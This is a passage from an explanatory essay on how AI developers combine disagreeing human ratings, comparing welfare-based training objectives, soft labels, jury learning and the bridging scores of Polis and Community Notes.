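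Bakker and colleagues openly assumed, for simplicity, that preferences are "cardinal and comparable." This is a strong assumption for their reward model, because they turned each participant's ratings into choices between pairs of statements and trained the model to predict those choices. Adding a constant to all of one person's predicted scores would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices alone cannot show whether that person is better or worse off than someone else. A developer could improve on this by asking every rater to score a few shared reference answers, including a refusal and an insult. The scores would show how each person uses the scale, though not whether the insult hurts everyone equally.

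### Extreme and careless ratings

Under the egalitarian rule, one rater can decide the outcome by clicking the wrong button. If each rater has a 2% chance of entering a 1 by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with five raters and 87% with 100. Adding raters therefore makes the minimum score less reliable, even though it makes the average more reliable.

The other two rules are less sensitive to one mistaken score. If a rater enters a 1 instead of a 7, the average falls by 1.2 points with five raters and by 0.06 with 100. The *n*th root of the product falls by 32% with five raters and by 2% with 100. But if the scale starts at 0, one mistaken 0 makes the whole product 0, however many raters there are.

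Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate every statement twice and dropped the ratings of people whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. This filters out people who click at random, but not people who are consistently harsh. If someone gives every option a 1, all the options tie under the egalitarian rule. Someone who gives a 1 only to the options they dislike gains a great deal of influence, so raters also have a reason to exaggerate.

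A developer can soften the rule by maximising the average of the lowest tenth of ratings instead of the single lowest. With 100 raters, one accidental rating then changes the result by at most 0.6 points. However, one person's serious complaint may also have little effect, because it looks the same in the ratings as a careless one.

### Hostile preferences

Some people give an answer a low score because it treats a group they dislike with respect. Suppose four raters give such an answer 6 and a hostile rater gives it 1, while a colder version gets 4 from the first four and 3 from the hostile rater. The egalitarian rule picks the colder version, and so protects the rater who objects to treating the group with respect. The average picks the respectful answer, 5.0 to 3.8, but would pick the colder one if enough raters were hostile.

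A defender of welfare rules can reply that no one owes a rater the pleasure of someone else's humiliation. On this view, the developer should ask how an answer affects the rater's own life and leave out the rater's wishes about how other people should fare.

Such wishes are hard to filter out because raters can give the same score for different reasons. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, some participants disliked seeing the opposing side of an issue at all. One might have given a low score out of hostility to the people who held the other view, and another because they believed that presenting it would cause harm. Excluding every preference about other people would discard much of what raters can usefully contribute, such as concern for a vulnerable user. Someone has to judge which preferences deserve weight, and raters may split over that in the same way they split over the answers.

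### Training models on egalitarian and Nash objectives

Standard training resembles a utilitarian rule, but it averages over labels rather than people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a single reward model weights preferences by how often they appear in the data. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs can therefore have 100 times the influence of one who labels 10. In a controlled experiment, learning rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups with different preferences.

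MaxMin-RLHF (2024), the best-known egalitarian method, trains one reward model for each group of raters and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing several objectives makes training unstable and that the additional reward models require more computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that such methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of the links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

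MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward across many requests, then takes the minimum across groups, so a group can do badly on one request if it does well on others. The method also has the zero-point problem. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to a group's reward for every answer leaves the group's predicted choices unchanged but can stop it from looking worst off, so some convention has to set the level of each group's rewards.

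MaxMin-RLHF can also fail small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the raters. With few ratings to learn from, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, so training optimized for a poor estimate of what the minority wanted. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns features of good answers from everyone's ratings and uses each group's own ratings only to decide how much those features matter to that group. This method depends on the groups having something in common, but it raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue.

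Training a model to maximize the minimum reward across groups may not even produce the best result for the worst-off group. Srewa and colleagues trained three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to match how groups answer survey questions. They compared training on the average reward across groups, training on the minimum, and their own method, which gives every group some weight but gives more to those that have done badly so far. On questions from an international survey, their method gave the worst-served country a better score than training on the minimum for all three models. It improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with training on the average.

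This is probably because training on the minimum uses only one group's reward at each step and discards the information in the others. A developer with egalitarian aims may therefore do better to train on a rule that favors the worst-off group less strongly, and use the minimum to judge the result. However, when one model ranked answers to American survey questions, training on the minimum gave the worst group a higher reward (0.294 against 0.285), though the average was lower (0.434 against 0.499). The "groups" in these tests were predictions from another model, and the reward measured how closely the trained model's output matched a group's likely answers rather than anyone's welfare.

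Evidence for Nash objectives is thinner. *GTAlign* (2025) trained models on a product-type combination of two welfare scores, one for the user and one for the language model. This combination gave higher social welfare than a weighted sum or either score alone, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. This suggests that a product can work as a training reward, but the experiment did not involve several people who disagreed. "Nash learning from human feedback" does not provide that evidence either, because it looks for a Nash *equilibrium*, a stable point in a game between two players, and does not maximise a product of benefits (*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, 2025).

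Developers can also use welfare functions to decide which ratings to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with AI predictions of each person's preferences and buys human labels where they would add most to group welfare. It defines a person's welfare as the accuracy of the labels that represent them, which is easier to compare between people than satisfaction. In one setting, equivalent to α = 6 with extra weight for a chosen group, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. The preferences were synthetic, so the result has not been tested with real raters.

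Ding and colleagues also had to choose a zero point for the accuracy scale. They add 0.5 to everyone's score before applying the welfare function. With this shift, the same small gain counts about four times as much for someone with an original score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9, rather than about eleven times as much.

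## The case for reporting the spread of judgments

Each of the rules above turns the raters' judgments into one result. A developer who keeps only that result can't tell how divided the raters were. For example, a comment that two of three raters call sexist gets the same majority label as one that all three call sexist, and anyone who later uses the label will treat the third rater's view as a mistake. Supporters of the remaining approach think that disagreement is information and that developers should therefore record and report the spread of judgments.

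Supporters of reporting the spread argue mainly that a single label misstates what people think. People who lose a fair vote still hold their view, even if the vote can settle what a developer should do, as supporters of majority rule argue. A set of majority labels may also not match any one person's views. Suppose each of three raters rejects a different one of three posts and accepts the other two. Each post is then accepted by a majority, although no rater accepts all three. Gordon's dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, calls the imaginary person behind such labels an "aggregate pseudo-human".

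Keeping the individual ratings also lets a developer change the rule for combining them later. The developer can calculate a majority label from the ratings but can't recover the ratings from the label. A soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer, preserves only some of the information in the ratings. In the earlier example with 70 raters in one faction and 30 in the other, answers Y and Z both had 60 approvals, so their soft labels are identical. Only a record of who gave each rating shows that everyone in the smaller faction approved of Z. Keeping that record is called *perspectivist annotation*.

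Opinion within a country is often widely spread. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and people's answers from different countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support.

### Training on soft labels

Suppose 7 of 10 raters call an answer acceptable, so its soft label is 0.7 acceptable and 0.3 unacceptable. A model reads the answer and gives a probability *q* that it is acceptable. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *cross-entropy* between the soft label and the model's prediction, which here is

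−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

With the majority label, the target is 1 for "acceptable", and the loss is −ln *q*.

| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | **0.61** | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | **0.01** |

The loss with the soft label is lowest when the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7, the share of raters who chose it. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty even though three raters disagreed.

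A developer can get the same effect without calculating shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the expected loss is the same if the program picks one rater's vote at random for each item on each pass through the data. Likewise, if a developer trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on individual choices and 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 99% prefer A, the gap is 4.6. Training on individual choices could therefore reduce the problem Zhang and colleagues found, where a reward model separated two answers almost as widely when raters were strongly divided as when they agreed.

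Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested these methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into categories. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with soft labels. Accuracy was slightly higher with soft labels, at 86.9% against 85.7%, so a model can learn the spread without getting worse at picking the most common answer. But people who disagree about a blurry photograph are unsure what they are looking at, so the experiment is not evidence about disputes over values.

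### Predicting raters and clusters of raters

Perspectivist annotation allows a model to predict what each rater would say. One common design has a shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each rater, trained only on that person's labels. This becomes impractical with thousands of raters, so other designs represent each rater by a short list of numbers and predict a label from the text and those numbers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement among raters and found that researchers had moved from predicting one consensus label towards predicting the labels of individuals and groups, and the distribution of labels, though few methods yet predict distributions.

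Many raters label too few items for a model to learn their habits. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one of the 11 raters supplied 46% of the labels and another supplied 4%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups raters by how often they agree on the items both have labelled. The method usually forms three clusters, takes a majority vote within each, and trains the model to predict the clusters' labels.

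Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages. Only 15 had enough raters to need clustering, so in the others they treated each rater as a cluster. On hate speech, their best method had an average macro-F1 score of 73.9 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to common and rare labels.

Some of this gain probably comes from failed training runs in the baseline. On isiZulu hate speech, the majority-label model scored 21.0 and the best clustered model 89.7. A model that gave every post the most common label would score about 23, so the baseline seems to have learned almost nothing. The study supports clustering as a way to predict the majority label, but it doesn't test whether minority views survive, because the final output was a majority vote over the clusters, scored against majority labels.

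### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) asks the person using a classifier to state whose judgments should count. The user chooses a jury by allocating seats to raters with particular characteristics, such as six women and six men. The system has already learned to predict the judgments of each rater in the dataset. It fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description, predicts each juror's decision and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times with new jurors and reports the median of the averages, with charts showing how the result varies.

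The seats act as weights. In the earlier example, 90% of faction A and 10% of faction B approved of answer X. A jury with eight seats for A and four for B would give X an expected approval of 63%, while a jury with six seats each would give it 50%. Equal seats produce the midpoint of the factions' approval rates, which is the bridging score in the simplified model of Community Notes. Seats in proportion to faction size produce the overall approval rate. Jury learning still requires a choice between these rules, but it makes the user state that choice openly.

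Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Consensus Trap* that changing the jury's composition in Gordon and colleagues' work altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. A user could therefore pick a jury to get the result they want on some items. Majority vote gives whoever recruits the raters the same power, but a list of jury seats is easier to challenge.

The jurors' decisions are also only predictions. If a group has supplied few labels, the model may rely on a stereotype of that group. Xu and Jurgens warn that characteristics such as race and gender do not uniformly predict how a person will judge an item, and that adding them to a model may improve its predictions only a little.

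### Values and errors in split labels

The case for keeping disagreement is much stronger when the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people than when it comes from haste or confusion. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied the source of disagreement in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts.

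Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, a second on soft labels and a third with a separate output for each of 106 raters. On posts that split the raters, the models predicted the majority's label 55–58% of the time and a minority rater's label 29–31% of the time. On unanimous posts, they predicted the raters' label 80–83% of the time. The researchers treat the lower figure on split posts as a failure that neither soft labels nor separate outputs fixed.

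However, they measured accuracy against the majority label. When raters split two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches that label only 67% of the time, so a model that imitated people perfectly would also do worse on split posts. There was no reason to expect the soft-label model to do better on this measure, because it was trained to predict the spread. The models' confidence when they chose the wrong label on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" is more relevant. It averaged 71% for the model trained on majority labels, 65% for the soft-label model and 50% for the model with separate outputs.

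HateXplain's raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. For each pair of raters, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. If careless reading had caused most of the disagreement, we would expect less overlap between raters who chose different labels.

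This suggests that the raters often noticed the same words but set different thresholds for hate. Some disagreements could still be mistakes, because two people can mark the same slang term when only one understands it. Three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise, as the researchers acknowledge.

*What Majority Labels Hide* has stronger evidence, because its raters judged some items twice. The study collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in it as sexist or not, and they split on 34.1% of the comments. They were at least 95% accurate on hidden test items with clear answers. When raters later saw 96 comments again, they changed their labels 6.6% of the time.

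These figures allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement came from raters wavering. Suppose all three raters had the same probability *p* of calling a given comment sexist. One rater's two answers would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three raters would split with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). The share of split comments would therefore be 1.5 times the rate at which raters changed their minds, or 9.9%. The actual share was more than three times as high, so most of the splits probably came from lasting differences between the raters.

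The estimate relies on few repeated comments, and raters may have remembered their earlier answers. Lasting differences between raters can also come from lasting misunderstandings. Repeated items still matter because they show how often raters contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters did so about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, three raters with no lasting differences would split on 37.5% of yes-or-no items, slightly more than in the Arabic data. A high rate of disagreement alone is therefore not evidence of different values.

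Munir and colleagues put much more weight on values. They reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argue that methods that treat raters as "noisy sensors" wrongly count differences of outlook as errors. They also point out that recorded agreement can be false, because workers who fear losing pay may guess what the client wants, and a developer can raise agreement statistics by removing raters who dissent.

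The review documents these problems in many settings but can't show how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset comes from values. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which would tend to find papers critical of standard practice. Munir and colleagues also cite research from conflict zones, where disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and local experts had to resolve it through discussion. If discussion can resolve a disagreement, missing context probably caused much of it.

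### What training on disagreement changes

The Arabic study also tested whether keeping the disagreement improves a model. It trained two language models on the comments, each in three versions, using majority labels, soft labels or separate outputs for raters. All three versions predicted the majority label about equally well. Soft labels brought the predicted shares closer to the raters' shares in seven of eight comparisons on split comments, but made the predictions worse in six of eight on unanimous ones. The models seem to have moved many predictions towards the middle without learning which comments divide people.

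Given one comment that split raters and one on which they were unanimous, the best model rated the split one as more uncertain 67% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a simple model based only on which words appeared reached about 60%. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending posts to human reviewers when a model's confidence is low, but a filter this weak would miss many disputed posts and send reviewers many undisputed ones.

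The individual labels were also useful for judging errors. The researchers examined errors by hand and found 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". For 14 of these, one of the three raters had chosen "sexist". A system that flags such a comment agrees with that rater, but a test against majority labels counts the flag as an error. Developers can therefore benefit from keeping individual ratings for testing, even if they train on majority labels.

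### From a spread to a decision

The most obvious objection to reporting the spread is that a system often has to act. If 60% of raters think a chatbot should answer a request and 40% think it should refuse, the chatbot can't do both. The developer still needs a threshold or some other decision rule, which raises the same disagreements over majority vote, bridging and welfare rules.

Supporters can accept this and still object to making the decision before training. The right threshold depends on the relative harm of an unwanted warning and a missing one, so one platform may require two-thirds support and another only half. Both can use the same soft label. A majority label would suit only the second platform, because the first could not tell from it which items had between one-half and two-thirds support.

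Leaving the decision until later also risks letting an engineer make it by setting a threshold without explaining it. A developer who reports a spread should therefore also publish the rule that turns it into an action.

### The size and make-up of the panel

A soft label is only as reliable as the sample of raters behind it. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen raters approve of an item, the usual 95% margin of error is

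1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 60% approval, the margin of error is about 43 percentage points for 5 raters and 10 points for 100. The formula is rough for small samples, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer. If 3 of 5 raters approve, the approval rate in the population they come from could plausibly be from 15% to 95%. If 60 of 100 approve, the range is about 50% to 70%.

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item. Three raters will all agree a quarter of the time even when the population is evenly divided, so some of the Arabic comments with unanimous ratings may still be disputed.

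Majority labels are subject to the same sampling error. When 60% of a population approves of an item, a majority of five random raters will disapprove 32% of the time. A soft label at least shows that the vote was close, though a developer should report the number of raters as well as the share.

A model can also learn from patterns across thousands of items, so it need not reproduce all the sampling error in each item's few votes. In the photograph experiment with five votes per item, training on one vote at a time worked slightly better than training on the shares, reducing the models' average loss against the full set of human votes from 0.586 to 0.560. Models trained on all the votes had a loss of about 0.51, so the better training method made up for only part of the missing data.

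Adding raters does not help if the panel does not represent the public. For answer X, a panel with 70% of its members from faction A reports 66% approval, but one with 40% from A would report 42%. Either figure could have a tiny margin of error and still be far from the public's actual approval rate.

In the Arabic study, each dialect's panel had two men and one woman, and all nine raters were aged 20 to 31. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of potential raters in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which most labelling tasks do not support. People excluded this way are missing from the reported spread as well as from the majority label.

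A developer that knows each rater's faction and each faction's share of the population can weight the ratings to match. Weighting cannot recover the views of a group with no raters, and it requires a decision about which population matters. For a chatbot, that could be its users, the country's adults or the people its answers affect. Supporters of reporting can reply that every rule depends on who supplies the ratings, and they can reduce the problem by describing the panel next to the result.

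### Fringe views

Reporting the spread can also make a fringe view look more respectable than omitting it would, for example when a chatbot tells users that 4% of raters think a minority group deserves fewer rights. The usual reply is that the figure shows how unpopular the view is, whereas a list of "both sides" would make it look equally popular.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model that aims to match the share of people who hold each view and one that aims to present a range of relevant or defensible views, regardless of how many people hold them. The first aim includes fringe views in proportion to their support, while the second can exclude them. But the second requires someone to decide which views are defensible, and raters may disagree about that too.

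Small shares are also the easiest to produce by accident. If 3% of raters click the wrong button, three people on a panel of 100 will appear to hold a view that nobody on the panel holds. A developer can ask those raters again before reporting their answers. For questions of fact, the developer can report the evidence instead of the vote. A model that reports what share of raters believe a false claim should also state that the claim is false.

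### Three ways to use the spread

A chatbot can show users the spread, for example by describing a panel of raters and saying that 60% of them approved of a statement. This suits questions about what people think, and it shows users that people disagree. But the figure must come from ratings or from a tested prediction of them, not from the model's uncertainty alone. If a model gives an answer a probability of 50%, people may be evenly divided or the model may not understand the question. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) cites earlier work showing that standard tests of a model's confidence do not distinguish these two cases.

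A chatbot could instead sample its answers in proportion to the spread of judgments, which has the same effect as following one randomly chosen rater each time. Each view then appears in proportion to its support across many conversations, but each user sees only one answer and doesn't learn that raters disagree. Someone who asks twice may also get contradictory advice. The method is particularly unsuitable for dangerous requests, because if 10% of raters would allow a harmful answer, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting it at least once.

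Current models do not reliably report the spread of judgments, even where that would be suitable. *Demographic Pluralism* found that models often put too much probability on one option when people are divided. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried to train a model's answers to match a distribution of human values. One attempt combines models of different communities, weighting each by its community's share of the population. It assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

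The third option is to let users choose a viewpoint, as jury learning lets an operator choose a jury. A user could ask how a religious conservative would judge a film, or set a permanent preference for stricter moderation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls this *steerable pluralism* and judges an answer by whether it is faithful to the chosen viewpoint. The share of people who hold that viewpoint does not matter, so a small group can get answers that suit it without winning a vote.

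Letting users choose which group's judgments to follow works best when the answer mainly affects the user. A preference for blunt film reviews has little effect on other people, but a preference for insults can harm the person insulted, whose own judgment may deserve special weight. Offering this choice also requires more data than showing the spread of judgments, because the developer needs enough ratings from each group to represent its view accurately. The developer also should not assume that everyone in a group agrees.

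## Which divisions count, and whose views each rule favours

A bridging score can change greatly when the designer divides the same raters differently. Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve of a statement about pensions. Half of the raters are on the political left and half on the right, and 30 on each side approve, so minimum group approval is 60%. But all 50 raters under 40 approve and only 10 of the 50 older ones do, so if the designer groups raters by age instead, minimum group approval is 20%.

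Designers identify factions in three main ways. Remesh uses groups that organisers name in advance, such as nationalities. Polis computes clusters from the votes. Community Notes places each rater on a learned scale of viewpoints, without sorting anyone into groups.

### Named groups

Named groups are the easiest to explain and to challenge. Wojcik and colleagues mention an early example, a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts appealed to both self-reported Democrats and Republicans. Anyone who thinks party is the wrong division can see that the designers used it and object.

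The choice of groups determines whose objections can hold a statement back. In their work with peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who were grouped separately because they may not fully identify with either side. About 120 people took part in the joint stage. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side, but the score uses each group's approval rate, so larger groups had no extra influence. All ten published statements had at least 84% agreement in every group. The participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

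A designer who worries about leaving someone out can add more groups, by age, gender or religion, but each added group makes it more likely that at least one will show a low approval rate by chance. Suppose that 80% of people in every group approve of a statement, and that 20 people from each group vote. The lowest observed rate averages about 72% with 3 groups and about 62% with 20.

On Remesh the problem is worse because participants vote on only some of the statements and a program predicts the rest. A wrong prediction about one small group can rule out a statement that the main opponents agree on. Konya and colleagues therefore used the Community Notes model, which needs no named groups, to make a second list of candidate statements, and combined the two lists. Everyone then voted on the final statements, so none of those votes were predicted.

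*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), an earlier paper on the Remesh process, makes two criticisms of minimum group approval: it takes no account of how large each group is, and the least agreeable group determines the whole score. The paper proposes an adjustable alternative, which multiplies the influence of each group's approval rate *a* by

*e*^(α(*b* − *a*)) × *s*^β,

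where *b* is the lowest approval rate in any group and *s* is the group's share of the population. When α is very large and β is 0, only the lowest rate matters. A smaller α lets the other groups count too. Setting β to ½ gives weight to the square root of a group's size, as in Penrose's principle. This makes the compromise between people and groups explicit, but the designer still has to choose the groups and both settings.

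### How Polis forms its clusters

Polis looks for groups in the votes instead of naming them in advance. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe three main steps in *Polis*.

1. The program builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
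2. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map by principal components analysis, which finds the two directions in which the votes vary most. People who vote alike end up close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so the program moves them outwards again. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up √(100/25) = 2 times as far from the centre.
3. It sorts the people on the map into clusters with *k*-means, a method that assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre. The program tries every number of clusters from two to five and keeps the number with the best *silhouette coefficient*. This measure is high when people are close to their own cluster and far from the next one.

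The program then estimates each cluster's approval of a statement as (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2) and multiplies the estimates together. The added 1 and 2 matter when there are few votes. A cluster with no votes counts as 50% in favour, and one where all three voters disagree with the statement counts as 20% in favour rather than 0%.

The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. With five groups, a statement scores 0.05 if four groups support it unanimously and 5% of the fifth support it, but 0.24 if it has 75% support in all five.

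The number of clusters can also change the winner. In the earlier example with 70 raters in faction A and 30 in B, answer Z (43% approval in A, 100% in B) had a higher product of approval rates than answer Y (60% in both). Now suppose that *k*-means splits A into two clusters because its members disagree about some other matter, and both halves still approve of Z at 43% and Y at 60%. Z's product falls to 0.43 × 0.43 × 1.00 = 0.18, while Y's is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.22. Y now wins because A's approval rate counts twice, although nobody has changed a vote. Each answer's minimum group approval would stay the same.

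The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect groups. It describes *k*-means as very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.

Clusters follow whatever divides the votes most, which may not be a division anyone would choose to bridge. Zhang and colleagues found more splits over length and detail than over anything else in everyday AI training data, so clusters there might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. Bridging them would produce answers of a widely acceptable length but would not address political or religious disagreement.

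The choice of clusters has affected the training of a language model. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to collect principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, they used Polis's group scores to help choose which principles to include, and Anthropic then trained a model on the chosen principles.

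Community Notes also follows the division that best explains the ratings, but it places raters on a scale instead of sorting them into groups. This suits raters whose views vary continuously, since a small difference between two moderates cannot put them in opposing factions. However, a single scale cannot represent a second division. Designers can add more scales, but they then have to decide how many divisions the data can support.

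### Averaging over every split

Each of these methods uses one description of how people are divided. Blair and colleagues argue that a better score would account for many divisions. To score an item, their method uses each of the other items in the data to split people into those who approve of that other item and those who do not. It scores the item on each split and averages the results, so nobody has to name groups or choose a number of clusters.

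Suppose six people vote on statements A and B. Two people approve of B, and one of them also approves of A. Three of the other four approve of A. When the six are divided by their vote on B, A therefore has approval rates of 50% and 75%, which gives a minimum of 0.50 and a product of 0.375. If there were 50 other statements instead of one, each would divide the voters in its own way, and there would be 50 such scores to average.

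Blair and colleagues prove that a score must have this form if it satisfies three conditions, and that every score of this form satisfies them:

- *Additivity*: when two sets of items are combined, an item's score is the average of its scores on each set, weighted by the number of items in each.
- *Anonymity*: scores stay the same when people exchange their entire voting records.
- *Homogeneity*: copying every voter the same number of times leaves the scores unchanged.

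The last two conditions are mild. The result depends mainly on additivity, which is easier to question because it makes every item count equally as evidence of how people are divided. If participants submit 20 versions of the same complaint about taxes, the split over taxes counts 20 times. The people who write and moderate the statements therefore decide which divisions count, instead of the person who names the groups. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more statements and moderators to remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes, but someone then has to judge which statements are platitudes.

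The designer must also choose how to score an item on each split. Minimum group approval favours equal approval rates across groups, a property Blair and colleagues call *proportionality*. Polis's product favours equal numbers of approvers from each group, which they call *connectivity*.

Polis's product is hard to average over splits of different sizes. Suppose 30 people in each of two groups approve of an item. The product is 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. The only difference is that the 40 people who disapprove all belong to one group in the first case and are divided equally in the second. It isn't obvious that concentrating disapproval in one group should raise the score, and supporters of group vetoes would say that it is worse than spreading the same disapproval across both.

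Blair and colleagues avoid taking a side by ignoring where the disapprovers are. If the first group contains a share *w* of all voters and the approval rates are *a*₁ and *a*₂, their *pairwise disagreement* score is

4 × (*w* × *a*₁) × ((1 − *w*) × *a*₂).

Both cases then score 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. For any one split, this score ranks items in the same order as Polis's product. Averaged over all splits, it can be interpreted as a sum over every pair of people who approve of an item, where each pair adds the share of all items on which the two vote differently. An item scores well if many people approve of it and those people usually disagree with each other, which is close to the original idea of bridging.

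For proportionality, they apply the introduction's formula to each split in turn, with the parameter *p* setting where the score falls between total approval and minimum group approval. They call these scores the *p*-mean family.

### Tests on French voters and Polis data

Blair and colleagues recreated Polis's clusters and product score and compared that score with pairwise disagreement and minimum approval, both averaged over every split. They used data from experiments during the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters, 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters, 12 candidates), in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked.

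In 2007, both new scores ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47% approval, while the Polis score ranked him 11th of 12. The Polis score's top candidate had lower approval and supporters who disagreed with each other less. In 2002, the Polis score and minimum approval both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin above him, with 40% approval but a less varied group of supporters.

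Blair and colleagues attribute Bayrou's low rank in 2007 to the particular clusters. One possible reason is that votes for a centrist also help determine the clusters. If his supporters form their own cluster, he could have 100% approval in it and 20% in each of two other clusters of the same size. His overall approval would be 47%, but the product of his three approval rates would be only 0.04, lower than that of a candidate with 35% approval in all three clusters. Clustering can therefore hide a bridging candidate by putting his supporters in a separate cluster.

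The new scores differ from Polis's in both the splits and the formula, so the test does not fully separate their effects. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that minimum group approval and the product of group approvals closely track each other in Polis conversations with two clusters, which makes the splits the more likely cause. Another check by Blair and colleagues supports this. On a Polis conversation with 371 statements, their version of the scoring reproduced the official scores exactly when they used Polis's own clusters. When they computed the clusters themselves, about 11% of pairs of statements changed order. Their clustering method was meant to copy Polis's, but it formed the clusters once at the end instead of updating them as votes arrived.

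People on Polis usually vote on only a small share of the statements; the median is 15.5% across the Polis conversations in a public library of voting data. To test how missing votes affect the scores, Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes and compared each score's new ranking with its ranking on the complete data. The two new scores stayed close to their original rankings, but Polis's score became noticeably less stable when less than half of the votes remained. When the researchers imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show and kept only a small share of the votes, the rankings from Polis's score were negatively correlated with the originals.

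This test probably exaggerates the problem for real conversations. The recreated method drops people with fewer than seven votes, and the 2007 data had only 12 candidates. If voters keep a random half of their votes, only about 39% of them still have seven or more, and if they keep 15.5%, about 2 of the 2,836 do. Clusters computed from so few people are bound to be unstable. In a Polis conversation with 54 statements, someone who votes on 15.5% of them has cast about eight votes, which means many participants would pass the filter. On three smaller datasets, with 60 to 82 voters each, the scores gave similar rankings on complete data, and Polis's score was closer to the others in stability.

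The three scores also ranked different statements first in a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, which had 339 voters. Under pairwise disagreement, the top statement was that the policy was a good but imperfect start on income inequality, which 72% approved of. Under averaged minimum approval, it was that businesses should not pay less than a livable wage (63%). Under Polis's score, it was a warning that customers would face higher prices and might spend less (59%). Each statement could plausibly count as bridging a division, but nobody asked the participants which they would accept as common ground.

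### Factions as the units of welfare

The *p*-mean scores have the same form as the welfare functions that developers apply to individual ratings. Blair and colleagues treat a group's approval rate as the benefit it receives, then combine these benefits across groups. Under this interpretation, total approval is a utilitarian rule, and minimum group approval is an egalitarian rule applied to factions instead of people. Polis's product is Nash welfare applied to clusters, of which there may be as few as two.

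A faction benefits from an answer only through its members, but a group score averages over those members first, so only inequality between factions affects it. Someone who ranks answers by minimum group approval is therefore egalitarian between factions but utilitarian within them. In the example with 70 and 30 raters, 28 members of faction A disapprove of answer Y. Y's score would be the same whether different members of the faction were outvoted on each item or the same 28 were outvoted on every item.

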